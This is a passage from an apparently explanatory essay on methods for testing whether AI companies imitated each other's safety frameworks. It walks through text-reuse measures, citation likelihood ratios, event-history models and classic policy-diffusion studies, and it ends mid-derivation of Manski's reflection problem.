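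The lawsuit is weak evidence of coordination so far. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an exemption from competition law, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Companies that watch and answer each other in public can reach similar positions without a private agreement. If the court eventually orders the companies to hand over internal documents, however, the drafts and messages could show when each began work on its proposals and what it knew of the other's plans.

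## What wording and acknowledgements can show

The wording of the frameworks may contain evidence of copying that their dates don't, because two companies can easily publish in the same week by chance but are very unlikely to write the same twenty-word sentence that way. Political scientists have developed ways to find text reuse in laws, where passages in one document match or closely paraphrase passages in another.

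### Three measures of similarity

The simplest method is to count the word sequences that two texts share. Suppose one company writes "We will pause training if the model crosses a danger threshold", and another writes "The company will pause training if the model reaches a danger threshold". The first sentence has eleven words, so it contains nine three-word sequences, from "we will pause" to "a danger threshold". The second has twelve words and ten sequences. Five sequences appear in both:

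- will pause training
- pause training if
- training if the
- if the model
- a danger threshold

Together the sentences contain 9 + 10 − 5 = 14 different sequences and share 5 of them, or 36%. Short sequences often match by accident, so researchers looking for copied passages usually count longer ones. The longest run these two sentences share is six words, so they have no ten-word sequence in common.

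Counting shared three-word sequences does not measure similarity in meaning. Adding "not" before "pause" in the first sentence reverses the promise, but the two versions still share 58% of their three-word sequences. "Development stops once tests show the system is too dangerous" means much the same as the original sentence but shares none of its three-word sequences.

Local alignment finds the stretches of two texts that match best, allowing for small differences. Biologists devised the method to compare genetic sequences. Matches add points, while mismatches and gaps, where one text has words that the other lacks, subtract them. If each matching word adds 2 points and each mismatch subtracts 1, the best alignment of the two invented sentences runs from "will" to the end. It has nine matching words and one mismatch, "crosses" and "reaches", so it scores 17. Stopping before the mismatch would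 give only 12. The different openings don't lower the score, so the method suits long documents that have only a paragraph in common.

Sentence embeddings compare meaning. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, or list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Researchers usually measure how close two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them:

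cos *θ* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Comparing them can show that "development stops" and "we will pause training" are close in meaning, but it will also show some closeness between any two documents on the same subject, whoever wrote them.

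Two policies can also get a low similarity score even when the people who wrote one knew the other. Manikonda and Outlaw (2026), in *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, used embeddings to compare the AI policies of eight American business schools with those of their own universities. Only the business schools at Berkeley and Northwestern had policies close to their university's. The other six presumably knew their university's policy but wrote something different.

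### What researchers found in copied laws

In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2014), Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp looked for the origins of the Affordable Care Act, the US health law known as Obamacare. They split every version of every bill from the 2009–10 Congress into about 120,000 sections and ran local alignment on pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences. Of the act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of bills introduced earlier. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching bills, although every Republican lawmaker opposed the act.

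It was unusually easy to tell which bills could have borrowed from which. The act began as a six-page bill about mortgages for military personnel, and the Senate later replaced the whole text, so the earlier health bills can't have copied it. Most bills, by contrast, circulate for months before they pass and may influence others in the meantime. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that text reuse cannot establish causality, and they relied on other evidence for particular claims. For example, the section of the act that gives employees breaks to express breast milk matches earlier bills from Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney, and Maloney's website confirms that the two worked to get the provision into the act.

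Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, applied local alignment to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. To check whether high scores meant similar policies, they used 1,000 bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had grouped by subject. Pairs that scored above 100 were usually in the same group, but most pairs in the same group scored much lower. A long matching passage is therefore good evidence that two bills contain similar policies, but bills without one can still be similar. Overall, local alignment did only slightly better than a simple comparison of word counts.

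Linder and colleagues also found that Republicans in different states wrote more similar bills than Democrats did. About 0.66% of Republican pairs scored above 100, compared with 0.43% of Democratic pairs. The researchers attribute this to a more unified Republican agenda. Draft bills that circulated mainly among Republicans would produce the same pattern.

In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) asked which states copy most. They collected nearly 400 bills on twelve policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, and counted how often each word appeared in each bill, ignoring word order. They then compared each new law with earlier ones by the cosine similarity of their word counts, scaled from 0 to 100, and recorded its highest score.

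Legislatures with short sessions, low pay and few staff copied more. The researchers' models predict that a law from California, which has the most professional legislature, would score 14 to 21 points lower than one from New Hampshire, which has the least professional. Scores were also about nine points higher when an outside organisation had circulated a model bill on the policy. If AI companies behave the same way, we should expect more word-for-word copying from companies with few safety staff than from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

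### Texts with a common parent

States may appear to copy each other when they are all copying the same model bill, as Hansen and colleagues point out. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scores 88 out of 100 for similarity to Florida's 2005 law. But an article published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2015) gives it a score of 0.948, or about 95 out of 100, for similarity to a 2005 model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which supplies conservative draft laws to state legislators.

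The two scores come from separate analyses, so a difference of seven points may not mean much. Still, ALEC's model is at least as good a candidate for Oklahoma's source as Florida's law. The scores also don't show whether ALEC drew on Florida's law or Florida drew on ALEC's draft. If ALEC had followed Florida, Florida would have influenced Oklahoma through the model bill, much as Anthropic might have influenced later companies through METR.

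A study of school policies on AI contains a clearer case. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared documents from 35 states and Puerto Rico using word sequences and sentence embeddings. They found 6,239 shared ten-word sequences and 88 nearly identical shared sentences. The first figure is so large partly because the sequences overlap, so a single copied passage of 100 words would contribute 91 of them.

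West Virginia's and Utah's guidance documents share wording because both states adapted a template from TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative. Wyoming used the same template word for word. Someone who compared only the West Virginia and Utah documents would probably conclude that Utah had copied West Virginia, because the latest version of West Virginia's guidance dates from March 2025 and Utah's from March 2026.

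TeachAI's template could explain the shared wording without any copying between the two states, but Utah could still have found that wording in West Virginia's document. West Virginia's changes to the template would be the best clue. If Utah's text contains those changes, Utah probably worked from West Virginia's document. If Utah kept template wording that West Virginia had changed, it must have had the template or another copy of it.

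### Inherited errors and odd details

Editors of ancient texts use similar reasoning, because many of these works survive only in copies of copies. If two manuscripts contain the same strange mistake, they probably descend from a copy that had it, since scribes working separately would rarely make the same one. Agreement on the correct words is weaker evidence of such a link, because both manuscripts may just be accurate.

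Copied mistakes also appear in legislation. In 2014, Governor Jay Nixon of Missouri vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute. Legislators had copied the error from an ALEC model bill, according to Hansen and colleagues. A correct citation would have been much weaker evidence of copying, because anyone drafting a bill on that subject would have needed it.

In a safety framework, a copied mistake might be a reference to a section that doesn't exist, or a technical term that the company uses but never defines. Odd details, such as a rule that makes sense only for the company that first wrote it, can also suggest copying. They are weaker evidence than mistakes, since two competent teams can sometimes make the same unusual choice.

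Researchers have to remove standard phrases before making any of these comparisons. Linder and colleagues give the example of two bills, from Alaska and North Carolina, that both contain the phrases "is amended by adding" and "compact for a balanced budget". Only the second phrase is about policy. They gave less weight to matches made up of words that were common in other matches. Wilkerson and colleagues trained a program to recognise standard phrases from examples that people had labelled. Even so, about 35% of the passages that their method first identified as shared policy ideas were false matches, and most of those were standard legal language.

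The equivalent in safety frameworks would include ordinary terms such as "safeguards" and "deployment", and wording from the Seoul commitments, since the companies had promised to cover the points listed there.

The remaining matches then need checking against every likely common source, including templates, government guidance and statutes. The American Civil Liberties Union (2026) makes this kind of comparison for AI legislation, comparing state bills with two model bills, one from the software company Workday and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

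A document can also borrow from several sources. Indiana's 2015 law on religious freedom combined a provision that South Carolina had already passed with another from Texas. It became apparent only after the two were combined that businesses could use them to discriminate against gay and transgender customers, and lawmakers quickly amended the law. A single similarity score for the whole text would hide this mixture, so researchers need to compare documents passage by passage.

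### The wording of the first three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind built frameworks with similar structures but gave the main parts different names, such as AI Safety Levels and Critical Capability Levels. A search for long sequences of shared words would probably find few matches. The three frameworks would probably score as similar if compared using embeddings, but so would most documents about when to stop developing a dangerous model.

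A company might reword a rival's policy to hide its borrowing, or because the policy is complex. Jansa and Hansen (2020), in *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures*, studied 18 policies and found that states reworded complex ones more than simple ones. A safety framework is complex, and each company has to fit it to its own teams and tests.

All three companies schedule tests by growth in effective compute, which is a fairly odd detail to share. They could have tested only at fixed dates or before each release, so the shared choice suggests some kind of contact. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose quite different intervals, so neither just copied the other's figure. AI researchers were also using effective compute before any of the frameworks existed. The detail would point to Anthropic rather than a shared source only if it was missing from METR's proposal and sample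 language.

Neither rival adopted Anthropic's most distinctive choice, its safety levels based on biosafety rules. If one had, that choice would be much harder to explain without Anthropic's influence, because addressing AI risk doesn't require a comparison to biosafety.

British officials are a more likely source than Anthropic for Google DeepMind's phrase "responsible capability scaling", but the phrase doesn't show where the company got its thresholds.

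### A proper test

Researchers could use Zhu's collection of public framework versions to make a much more careful comparison. They would add the other possible sources of the wording, including METR's proposal and sample language, the British guidance, the Seoul commitments and earlier research papers. For each passage in a framework, they would then look for the closest earlier passage in the whole collection.

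If companies imitated Anthropic, their passages should resemble Anthropic's more than METR's and repeat changes Anthropic made to METR's ideas. If they relied on METR, their passages should most closely match METR's own documents. If they responded separately to governments, their passages should mainly match official texts. If they responded separately to the same technical problem, they should agree on the general approach but share few unusual details.

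Revisions may be the most useful material. For bills with a long history, Wilkerson and colleagues recommend studying what changed after introduction and whether other bills from the same period can account for the changes. Researchers could do the same with frameworks by checking whether each sentence Anthropic added in a revision appears in the next versions of its rivals' frameworks. This would exclude everything the companies already had in common in 2023.

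The method also needs a check for false positives. Researchers could compare Anthropic's new sentences with versions its rivals had published earlier. Those versions can't have copied the new sentences, so any matches must have another cause, such as chance, a shared source or Anthropic copying a rival. Imitation of Anthropic would be plausible only if its new sentences matched its rivals' later versions clearly more often than their earlier ones.

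Human readers should judge the closest matches without knowing which company wrote each passage or when. Leaving this to one language model would be risky. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) asked five models to compare AI safety documents on fifteen topics and rate their similarity from 0 to 5. The choice of model substantially affected the results. Three human experts also rated two of the pairs of documents. The experts mostly agreed with each other, but the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models.

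Even researchers who test carefully could mistake a shared source for imitation. Suppose METR privately suggested the same sentence to Anthropic in 2023 and to OpenAI some months later. The public collection would contain Anthropic's version, then OpenAI's, and nothing from METR, so OpenAI would appear to have copied Anthropic. Researchers would need METR's drafts or emails to discover the mistake.

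### How much an acknowledgement is worth

A company that acknowledges a rival's safety policy may have taken something from it, or may only be mentioning earlier work out of politeness. An acknowledgement is good evidence of imitation only if companies that imitate are much more likely to write one than companies that don't.

Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the citation if the company imitated / probability of the citation if it did not

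Suppose we think there is a 40% chance that a company imitated its rival, or odds of 2 to 3, and then we see that it cites the rival. If 60% of imitators cite the rival and 40% of other companies do so out of courtesy, an imitator is 60 / 40 = 1.5 times as likely to include the citation. Multiplying the original odds by this likelihood ratio gives new odds of 1 to 1, so the chance of imitation rises to 50%.

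The table shows the same calculation for three possible observations. All the probabilities are invented.

| What we observe | Probability if the company imitated | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of imitation, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any citation of the rival | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 50% |
| No citation of the rival | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 31% |
| A statement that the company adapted a particular rule | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 93% |

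Few imitators would say specifically what they took from another company. But such a statement is much stronger evidence of copying than a general citation, because a company that was only being polite would hardly ever write it.

The school guidance suggests that general citations are weak evidence of influence. Memon and colleagues found 61 cases in which one state cited another. The citing document acknowledged taking something specific in only eight of them, as when Wisconsin described material as "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 were references or entries in lists of resources. Some of those states may have learned from the documents they listed, so eight is the minimum number of cases of influence.

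Citations of TeachAI allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio for copying its template. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI, but Memon and colleagues name only three states that reused the template. Even if all three cited TeachAI, so did 25 of the other 33, or 76%. The ratio is therefore at most 1 / 0.76, or about 1.3. Other states may have borrowed from TeachAI less obviously, which would make this estimate unreliable. An education department loses nothing by citing a nonprofit, whereas an AI company may not want to praise a competitor. Courtesy citations should therefore be rarer between AI companies, so a citation of a rival should be stronger evidence of copying.

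OpenAI's first framework links to ARC Evals' proposal in a general acknowledgement, but doesn't mention a particular rule that OpenAI had adopted. If there was a 60% chance that OpenAI would link only to ARC Evals when following ARC Evals, and a 20% chance when following Anthropic, the link favours ARC Evals as the source by three to one. But if OpenAI was reluctant to name a competitor, the second figure might be 50%, and the link would favour ARC Evals only slightly.

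Google DeepMind's footnote helps even less in choosing between sources, because it cites all four likely ones together. A company that had relied on any one of them might have written the same footnote. We also can't treat the two companies' acknowledgements as independent and multiply their likelihood ratios, because Google DeepMind may have cited other frameworks partly in response to OpenAI having done so.

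All these calculations depend on how often AI companies cite their rivals out of courtesy, and nobody has measured that. Researchers could estimate it from the documents that companies now publish to comply with Californian and European law. The companies had to write those documents whatever their rivals did, so a citation of a rival's policy in them is more likely to be a courtesy.

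## What event-history models can separate

An event-history model uses adoption dates and facts about each company at the time. For each month, it compares the companies that published a framework with those that could have but didn't. If the companies that published had closer ties to earlier adopters, that is evidence of influence, because a summit that affected all the companies equally could not explain the difference.

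### How the model works

The data have one row per company per month, up to and including the month when the company adopts by publishing its first framework. The outcome is 1 in that month and 0 in earlier months. The company then drops out of the data because it can no longer adopt for the first time. Researchers call the companies still in the data in a given month the risk set.

These are some of the rows for OpenAI and Microsoft, starting in the month after Anthropic published:

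| Company | Month | Publishes first framework | Summit deadline | Frameworks public by end of previous month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | November 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Microsoft | December 2023 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Microsoft | January 2025 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The model relates each company's hazard, the probability that it adopts in a given month if it has not adopted before, to three kinds of influence:

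*h*<sub>*it*</sub> = *F*(*a* + *b* *x*<sub>*it*</sub> + *c* *z*<sub>*t*</sub> + *β* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> *y*<sub>*j*,*t*−1</sub>)

- *h*<sub>*it*</sub> is the hazard of company *i* in month *t*.
- *x*<sub>*it*</sub> stands for the company's own traits, such as its size or how capable its models are.
- *z*<sub>*t*</sub> stands for outside pressure that is the same for every company that month, such as a deadline.
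- *y*<sub>*j*,*t*−1</sub> is 1 if company *j* had adopted by the previous month and 0 if not.
- *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the strength of the tie between the two companies, or how much attention *i* is likely to pay to *j*.
- *a*, *b*, *c* and *β* are numbers that researchers estimate from the data.
- *F* is an S-shaped curve that turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1.

The sum at the end is the company's exposure to earlier adopters. Suppose a company gives Anthropic a weight of 0.7 and Google DeepMind a weight of 0.3. Its exposure is 0.7 once Anthropic has published and 1 once both have. If the other terms add up to −4, *β* is 2 and *F* is the logistic curve, a common choice, the hazard is 1.8% a month with no exposure, 6.9% after Anthropic publishes and 11.9% after both do. If *β* is zero, earlier adopters don't affect the hazard.

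### State lotteries

Political scientists took up event-history models after *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) used them to study American state lotteries. New Hampshire adopted the first lottery in 1964, and 26 other states had adopted one by 1986. Earlier researchers had usually asked either whether states copied their neighbours or whether they responded to their own circumstances. Berry and Berry put both explanations into one equation. Their data had a row for each of 48 states in each year until it adopted a lottery, and only about 3% of the roughly 900 rows were adoptions.

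States were more likely to adopt a lottery if it was an election year, if their residents had higher incomes, and if fewer residents belonged to fundamentalist churches. After controlling for these factors, states were also more likely to adopt a lottery if more neighboring states had one.

For a state with weak finances, average income and average church membership in an election year, all the factors except its neighbours add up to about −2.02, and each neighbour with a lottery adds 0.25. Berry and Berry used the normal curve for *F*, which turns −2.02 into a 2% chance of adopting a lottery that year. With six such neighbours, the total is −0.52 and the chance is 30%. For a state with average finances in the year after an election, the same six neighbours raise the chance only from 0.1% to 6.5%.

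Berry and Berry predicted that neighbours would matter more to a state that already had reasons to adopt, and they counted this difference as support. But each neighbour adds 0.25 to the total in both cases. The difference comes entirely from the shape of *F*, which is nearly flat at low totals and steeper towards the middle, so it would have appeared in any data with a positive neighbour effect.

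Their neighbour effect could also have more than one cause. A state might adopt a lottery because its officials learned from a neighbour's, or because it was losing money when residents crossed the border to buy tickets. Both count as imitation under the definition used here, since the state acts because its neighbour did. The effect could also reflect something that made lotteries steadily more acceptable across the country, which would not be imitation. Berry and Berry's equation has no term for the passage of time, and the number of neighbours with a lottery could only rise, so this might have looked like the influence of neighbours.

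### The tetracycline study

A famous study of doctors seems to have gone wrong in this way. In November 1953 the drug company Lederle launched a new antibiotic, tetracycline, and the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how doctors in four small Illinois cities took it up. Their interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three whose advice they sought. The researchers used prescription records to find when each of 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug.

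Their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), concluded that tetracycline spread by social contagion, as doctors adopted it under the influence of colleagues who already used it. The book became a classic, and later researchers used its data to test new theories of how ideas spread.

In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) began by asking why doctors would have needed their colleagues' example to prescribe tetracycline. The drug was chemically similar to two successful antibiotics. It had fewer side effects than the alternatives and cost patients the same, and a doctor could soon see whether it had worked. The drug company Lederle also promoted it heavily, budgeting for 105 mailings to every physician in the United States in the first year, on top of visits from salesmen.

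By the doctors' own accounts, colleagues played a limited role in their adoption of the drug. Their first source of information about it was a salesman for 52% and a colleague for 10%. Their last source before adopting it was a salesman for 5% and a colleague for 28%. Colleagues may therefore have helped to persuade doctors who had already heard of the drug from Lederle.

*Medical Innovation* had left out advertising, although the project began as a study of advertising, done for Pfizer, one of Lederle's competitors. Van den Bulte and Lilien added it by counting advertising pages in three medical magazines. They assumed that an advertisement's effect faded by 25% a month, the rate that best fitted the data, so 100 pages in January would count as 75 in February and 56 in March.

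They then fitted event-history models to 121 of the doctors over 17 months, during which 105 adopted the drug. They measured exposure by direct ties between doctors and, separately, by similarity in whom the doctors knew, since doctors with the same contacts might compete for status. For each, they tried their own measure and one by the sociologist Ronald Burt, who had made the data public. The table compares the odds of adopting between a doctor with the greatest possible exposure and a doctor with none.

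| Measure of exposure | Odds ratio without advertising in the model | Odds ratio with advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ties | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Direct ties (Burt) | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Similar contacts | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Similar contacts (Burt) | 2.2 | 1.0 |

A ratio of 1 means exposure made no difference. All four effects lost statistical significance when the model included advertising. Van den Bulte and Lilien concluded that the earlier evidence of contagion was spurious, because exposure to other users had grown over the same months as Lederle's campaign.

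Their result is a little narrower than it sounds. Their advertising figure was the same for every doctor in any one month, so it accounted for anything that grew in step with Lederle's campaign, including any contagion that reached all doctors equally, such as a general impression that everyone was now prescribing tetracycline. The analysis could detect contagion only if it affected some doctors more than others in the same month. Doctors with more colleagues who had adopted were not clearly quicker to adopt than doctors with fewer.

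The statistics alone can't show that advertising was the cause rather than something else that grew at the same time, so Van den Bulte and Lilien relied on the history of the drug and its marketing. They acknowledged that their model combined hearing about the drug and deciding to use it into one step, which could hide a modest effect of colleagues on the decision.

Contagion can remain after researchers account for marketing. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar and colleagues, 2011) found it for another new drug after controlling for sales efforts and many other possible confounders. Its strength depended partly on how much of the drug earlier adopters prescribed. If AI companies behave similarly, a rival that visibly applies its safety framework may influence others differently from one that has only published it.

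For AI companies, the closest equivalent to Lederle's advertising is government pressure. It grew over roughly the same period as the number of published frameworks, so a model that left it out would probably indicate imitation even if there was none.

### Takeover defences and shared directors

Influence is easier to detect when some companies are much more exposed to earlier adopters than others are at the same time. In the 1980s, many American companies feared hostile takeovers and adopted "poison pills", which let existing shareholders buy new shares at a discount if an unwanted bidder acquired too large a stake. Gerald Davis, an organisational sociologist, found in 1991 that a company was more likely to adopt a pill if its directors also sat on the boards of companies that already had one.

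The takeover wave alone can't explain that result, because it threatened companies with and without such directors. But companies with many shared directors may be quicker to adopt anything new. In 1997, Davis and Henrich Greve compared the pill with another response to takeovers, the golden parachute, which guarantees executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a takeover. Poison pills spread quickly between companies that shared directors, while golden parachutes spread slowly between companies in the same area. If companies with many shared directors had been quick to adopt everything, parachutes should have spread through those directors too.

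Companies may also choose directors who already think as they do, and would then behave alike without influencing each other. To get around this, Shi (2025), in *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, used the rules that make many directors retire at a fixed age, most importantly 72. When a shared director retires under such a rule, the two companies lose their link for a reason unrelated to how similar they are. Shi found that sharing a director raised by about one percentage point the chance that one company would match the other's large dividend increase or stock split. The effects were smaller for new share issues and first dividends, and not statistically significant for the other four actions.

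Ties between companies may help spread one practice but not another, or may stop spreading it over time. Chu and Davis (2016) found that sharing directors with earlier adopters no longer explains how practices spread among American companies. Evidence that shared directors helped spread poison pills is therefore no reason to assume a similar effect among AI companies.

These studies would also be hard to repeat on AI companies. American law generally bars direct competitors from sharing directors, so the pairs that Shi studied were not direct competitors. AI companies are instead connected through people such as METR's advisers, whose contacts are not publicly recorded.

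### Learning separately

Policies that work can spread further than policies that fail even when governments learn only from their own experience. Researchers have taken this pattern, like an effect of ties, as evidence of influence, since governments that learn from each other should copy the successes.

Suppose ten governments each choose between two policies. Five start with policy A, which works for 80% of the governments that try it, and five start with policy B, which works for 20%. Each switches if its own policy fails. On average, four of the five that started with A keep it and four of the five that started with B switch to it, so eight end up with the more successful policy. The four that switched to A knew only that B had failed at home, though an observer might conclude that they had learned from A's success elsewhere.

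Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, modeled this problem mathematically, with governments choosing policies over two periods. The governments know each policy's ideological position, but at first they don't know how well it works. In one version they learn only from their own results, and in the other they also learn from each other's. Governments behave so similarly in the two versions that, Volden and colleagues argue, much of the accepted evidence that policies spread between governments could have come from governments acting independently.

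The versions also differ in ways that could help researchers design better tests. One likely difference is how willing governments are to go first, since waiting for others to take the risk helps a government only if it can learn from their experience. In *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, Adam (2016) simulated both kinds of government to reduce false findings of influence.

AI companies can also learn separately, as they may have done in 2025, when their own tests led them to add biological safeguards. An event-history model should therefore include each company's test results. Otherwise, companies that reach the same level of capability one after another will look as if they copied each other. Companies publish some of these results, but usually only when they release an AI model, which may be months after they first knew them.

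### What the model can say about safety frameworks

Anthropic adopted its framework before every other company. If every other company gives Anthropic the same weight, exposure to its framework is 1 in every row from October 2023 onwards. That leaves no rows without exposure to compare them with, so the data contain no information about *β*.

Counting all the earlier frameworks doesn't solve the problem. The count rises over time, but in any given month it is the same for every company, as it is for OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, so a model can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed over the same months. The safest way to allow for summits, news and better models is to give each month its own term in the equation, and those terms would absorb the count completely.

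Event-history models can separate copying from a shared cause only if some companies were more exposed to earlier frameworks than others. Researchers could give Anthropic's framework more weight for companies that sell similar models to similar customers, or that employ people who used to work with Anthropic's staff. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they might have paid more attention to its framework than Nvidia or Cohere did. Google DeepMind published third, but Amazon waited until the week of the Paris summit, so investment doesn't seem to have had a strong effect.

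An event-history model could cover October 2023 to February 2025 and include the eleven companies that published after Anthropic and the six Seoul signatories that never published. The data would have 251 rows, one for each company in each month that it began without having published. In February 2025, the month of the deadline, seven of the thirteen remaining companies published, a hazard of 54%. In the other sixteen months, four companies published in 238 rows, a hazard of 1.7% a month. The hazard was about 32 times as high in the deadline month.

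This comparison probably exaggerates the deadline's effect, because some companies may have had a framework ready and held it for the summit. The sample also leaves out companies that were never willing to promise a framework, because it includes only those that signed the commitments in 2024 or later.

Excluding the adoptions that the deadline accounts for leaves only four for testing imitation: those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic. If we count OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as Anthropic's close rivals, their hazard of adoption before February 2025 was 7.4% a month, about 8 times the 0.9% for the other companies. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from roughly 1.1 to 55, so the difference is barely statistically significant. If we add xAI to the close rivals, the ratio falls to 4.5, with an interval from 0.6 to 32, and the difference is no longer significant.

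The result thus depends on whether one company counts as a close rival, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Researchers should set the weights before they look at the dates, although anyone who studies these companies already knows the dates. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic's closest rivals also had some of the most capable models and the most contact with METR, and they might have published early for either reason.

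The results also depend on how much time each row of data covers. With monthly rows, the seven companies that published in February 2025 all have the same five earlier frameworks to follow, and their order within the month makes no difference. With daily rows, the model could attribute Microsoft's framework of 8 February partly to Meta's of 3 February, though Microsoft can hardly have written it in five days. A longer delay between exposure and response would be more realistic, but nobody knows how long it should be.

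Companies can also respond to what they expect their rivals to do. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that their model covers only colleagues' past behaviour, so it would miss a doctor who adopted a drug because they expected colleagues to adopt it. After Seoul, each signatory knew that its competitors had publicly promised a framework by the Paris summit. A company might have published to avoid being the only one without a framework, even if none of its close rivals had published yet. The equation can't detect this kind of imitation because the exposure term includes only companies that have already adopted.

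### How far eleven adoptions go

An old rule of thumb in medical statistics is that a model needs about ten events for each explanatory variable. Here the events are adoptions, so splitting months into days would add rows but no information about why companies publish. Twelve companies adopted a framework, but Anthropic's adoption can't help show the effect of earlier ones because it was the first. The remaining eleven are enough for about one variable, and the deadline is the obvious candidate.

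The rule is rough, and researchers often break it. Berry and Berry had 27 adoptions and seven variables, or fewer than four adoptions per variable. The tetracycline models with advertising had 105 adoptions and nine variables, or almost twelve per variable, which is one reason to trust them more.

A more exact calculation shows how strong imitation would have to be for researchers to detect it. Suppose a share *p* of the companies have close ties to the first adopter, and they adopt at *r* times the rate of the others. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect, researchers need about this many adoptions:

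*D* = 7.84 / (*p*(1 − *p*) (ln *r*)²)

If half the companies have close ties and there are eleven adoptions, *r* has to be about 5.4 for the effect to be detectable, meaning that companies with close ties adopt more than five times as fast as the others. Detecting a doubling of the rate, which would be a very important effect, would take about 65 adoptions, and detecting a 50% increase would take about 190. These figures are optimistic because they apply only if the model needs no other variables. If a study of the frameworks found no significant effect of ties, that would therefore be very weak evidence against imitation.

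### Pooling several practices

More months of data won't add many first frameworks, so researchers would need to study several safety practices together. Political scientists began this way in 1969, when Jack Walker compared American states by their adoption of 88 policies (Boehmke and Skinner 2012). Researchers later moved towards studying one policy at a time, partly because they doubted that such different policies were comparable, and Berry and Berry's method sped up the change. Boehmke and Skinner returned to the broader question of which states are generally innovative.

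If eleven companies followed the first adopter of each practice, six practices would provide 66 adoptions, just enough to detect a doubling of the rate. The counts in METR's inventory of common elements add up to 47 adoptions for the five elements described earlier, but a company that published all five in one document probably made one decision to publish, so its five identical dates add very little information beyond a single date.

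Practices that companies adopt at separate times would be better candidates. They include letting outside testers examine a model before release, paying people who find ways around its safeguards, using classifiers to block help with biological weapons, and publishing regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models. Researchers would have to find the date when each company adopted each practice.

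Even then, a company's decisions would not be fully independent, because a cautious company may adopt everything early. We can roughly estimate how much information this would lose with the formula for correlated cases that we applied to the twelve companies. If a company's decisions on different practices have a correlation of 0.1, researchers would need fourteen practices to get as much information as from six independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, no number of practices would be enough, because they could never provide more information than five independent ones.

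Studying practices with different first adopters would reduce this problem. If Anthropic went first on some, OpenAI on others and Google DeepMind on the rest, researchers could give each company its own term for how quickly it usually adopts, then test whether the same company moves faster when a close rival has gone first than when a distant one has. Comparing such practices would also help to solve the problem of a single first adopter that every company can see.

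Pooling assumes that ties have roughly the same effect for every practice in the group. The contrast between poison pills and golden parachutes gives reason to doubt this. A company might readily copy a rival's public report, which is a small burden, but ignore its rule for halting development. Researchers could estimate separate effects for more and less burdensome practices, but each estimate would then be based on fewer adoptions.

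The group also has to include practices that never spread. If researchers chose only practices that most companies now share, they would find that other companies nearly always followed the first adopter, whatever the reason. The data should therefore include both Anthropic's first framework and its Roadmap of safety goals, which no rival is known to have copied.

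## Why influence is hard to tell from likeness

Researchers use event-history models to look for imitation among companies with close ties. But such companies also tend to resemble each other and face the same events, so they would often act alike even if they ignored each other. Adding more companies and better dates to the data would not remove this problem.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with a question that parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey inspired him. They might have become friends because they both love danger, and each would have jumped anyway. Or they might both be standing on a bridge that is collapsing. Holding Joey back would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey's example influences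 him, but someone who only sees the two friends jump can't tell whether it does.

Homophily is the tendency of similar people or organisations to form ties. It can make a shared trait, such as a love of danger, into a confounder, which is a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and effect and so creates a misleading link between them. The collapsing bridge is also a confounder.

### The reflection problem

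The economist Charles Manski studied a closely related difficulty, which he named the reflection problem, in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). His later lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

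The same difficulty arises with a group's average behaviour and the behaviour of its members. Suppose we score each company's safety framework for strictness, and the score has three parts:

company's score = *β* × group's average score + company's own concern + shared pressure

Here *β* measures how strongly the group's average influences each member. Averaging both sides over the group and rearranging gives:

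group's average score = (average concern + shared pressure) / (1 − *β*)

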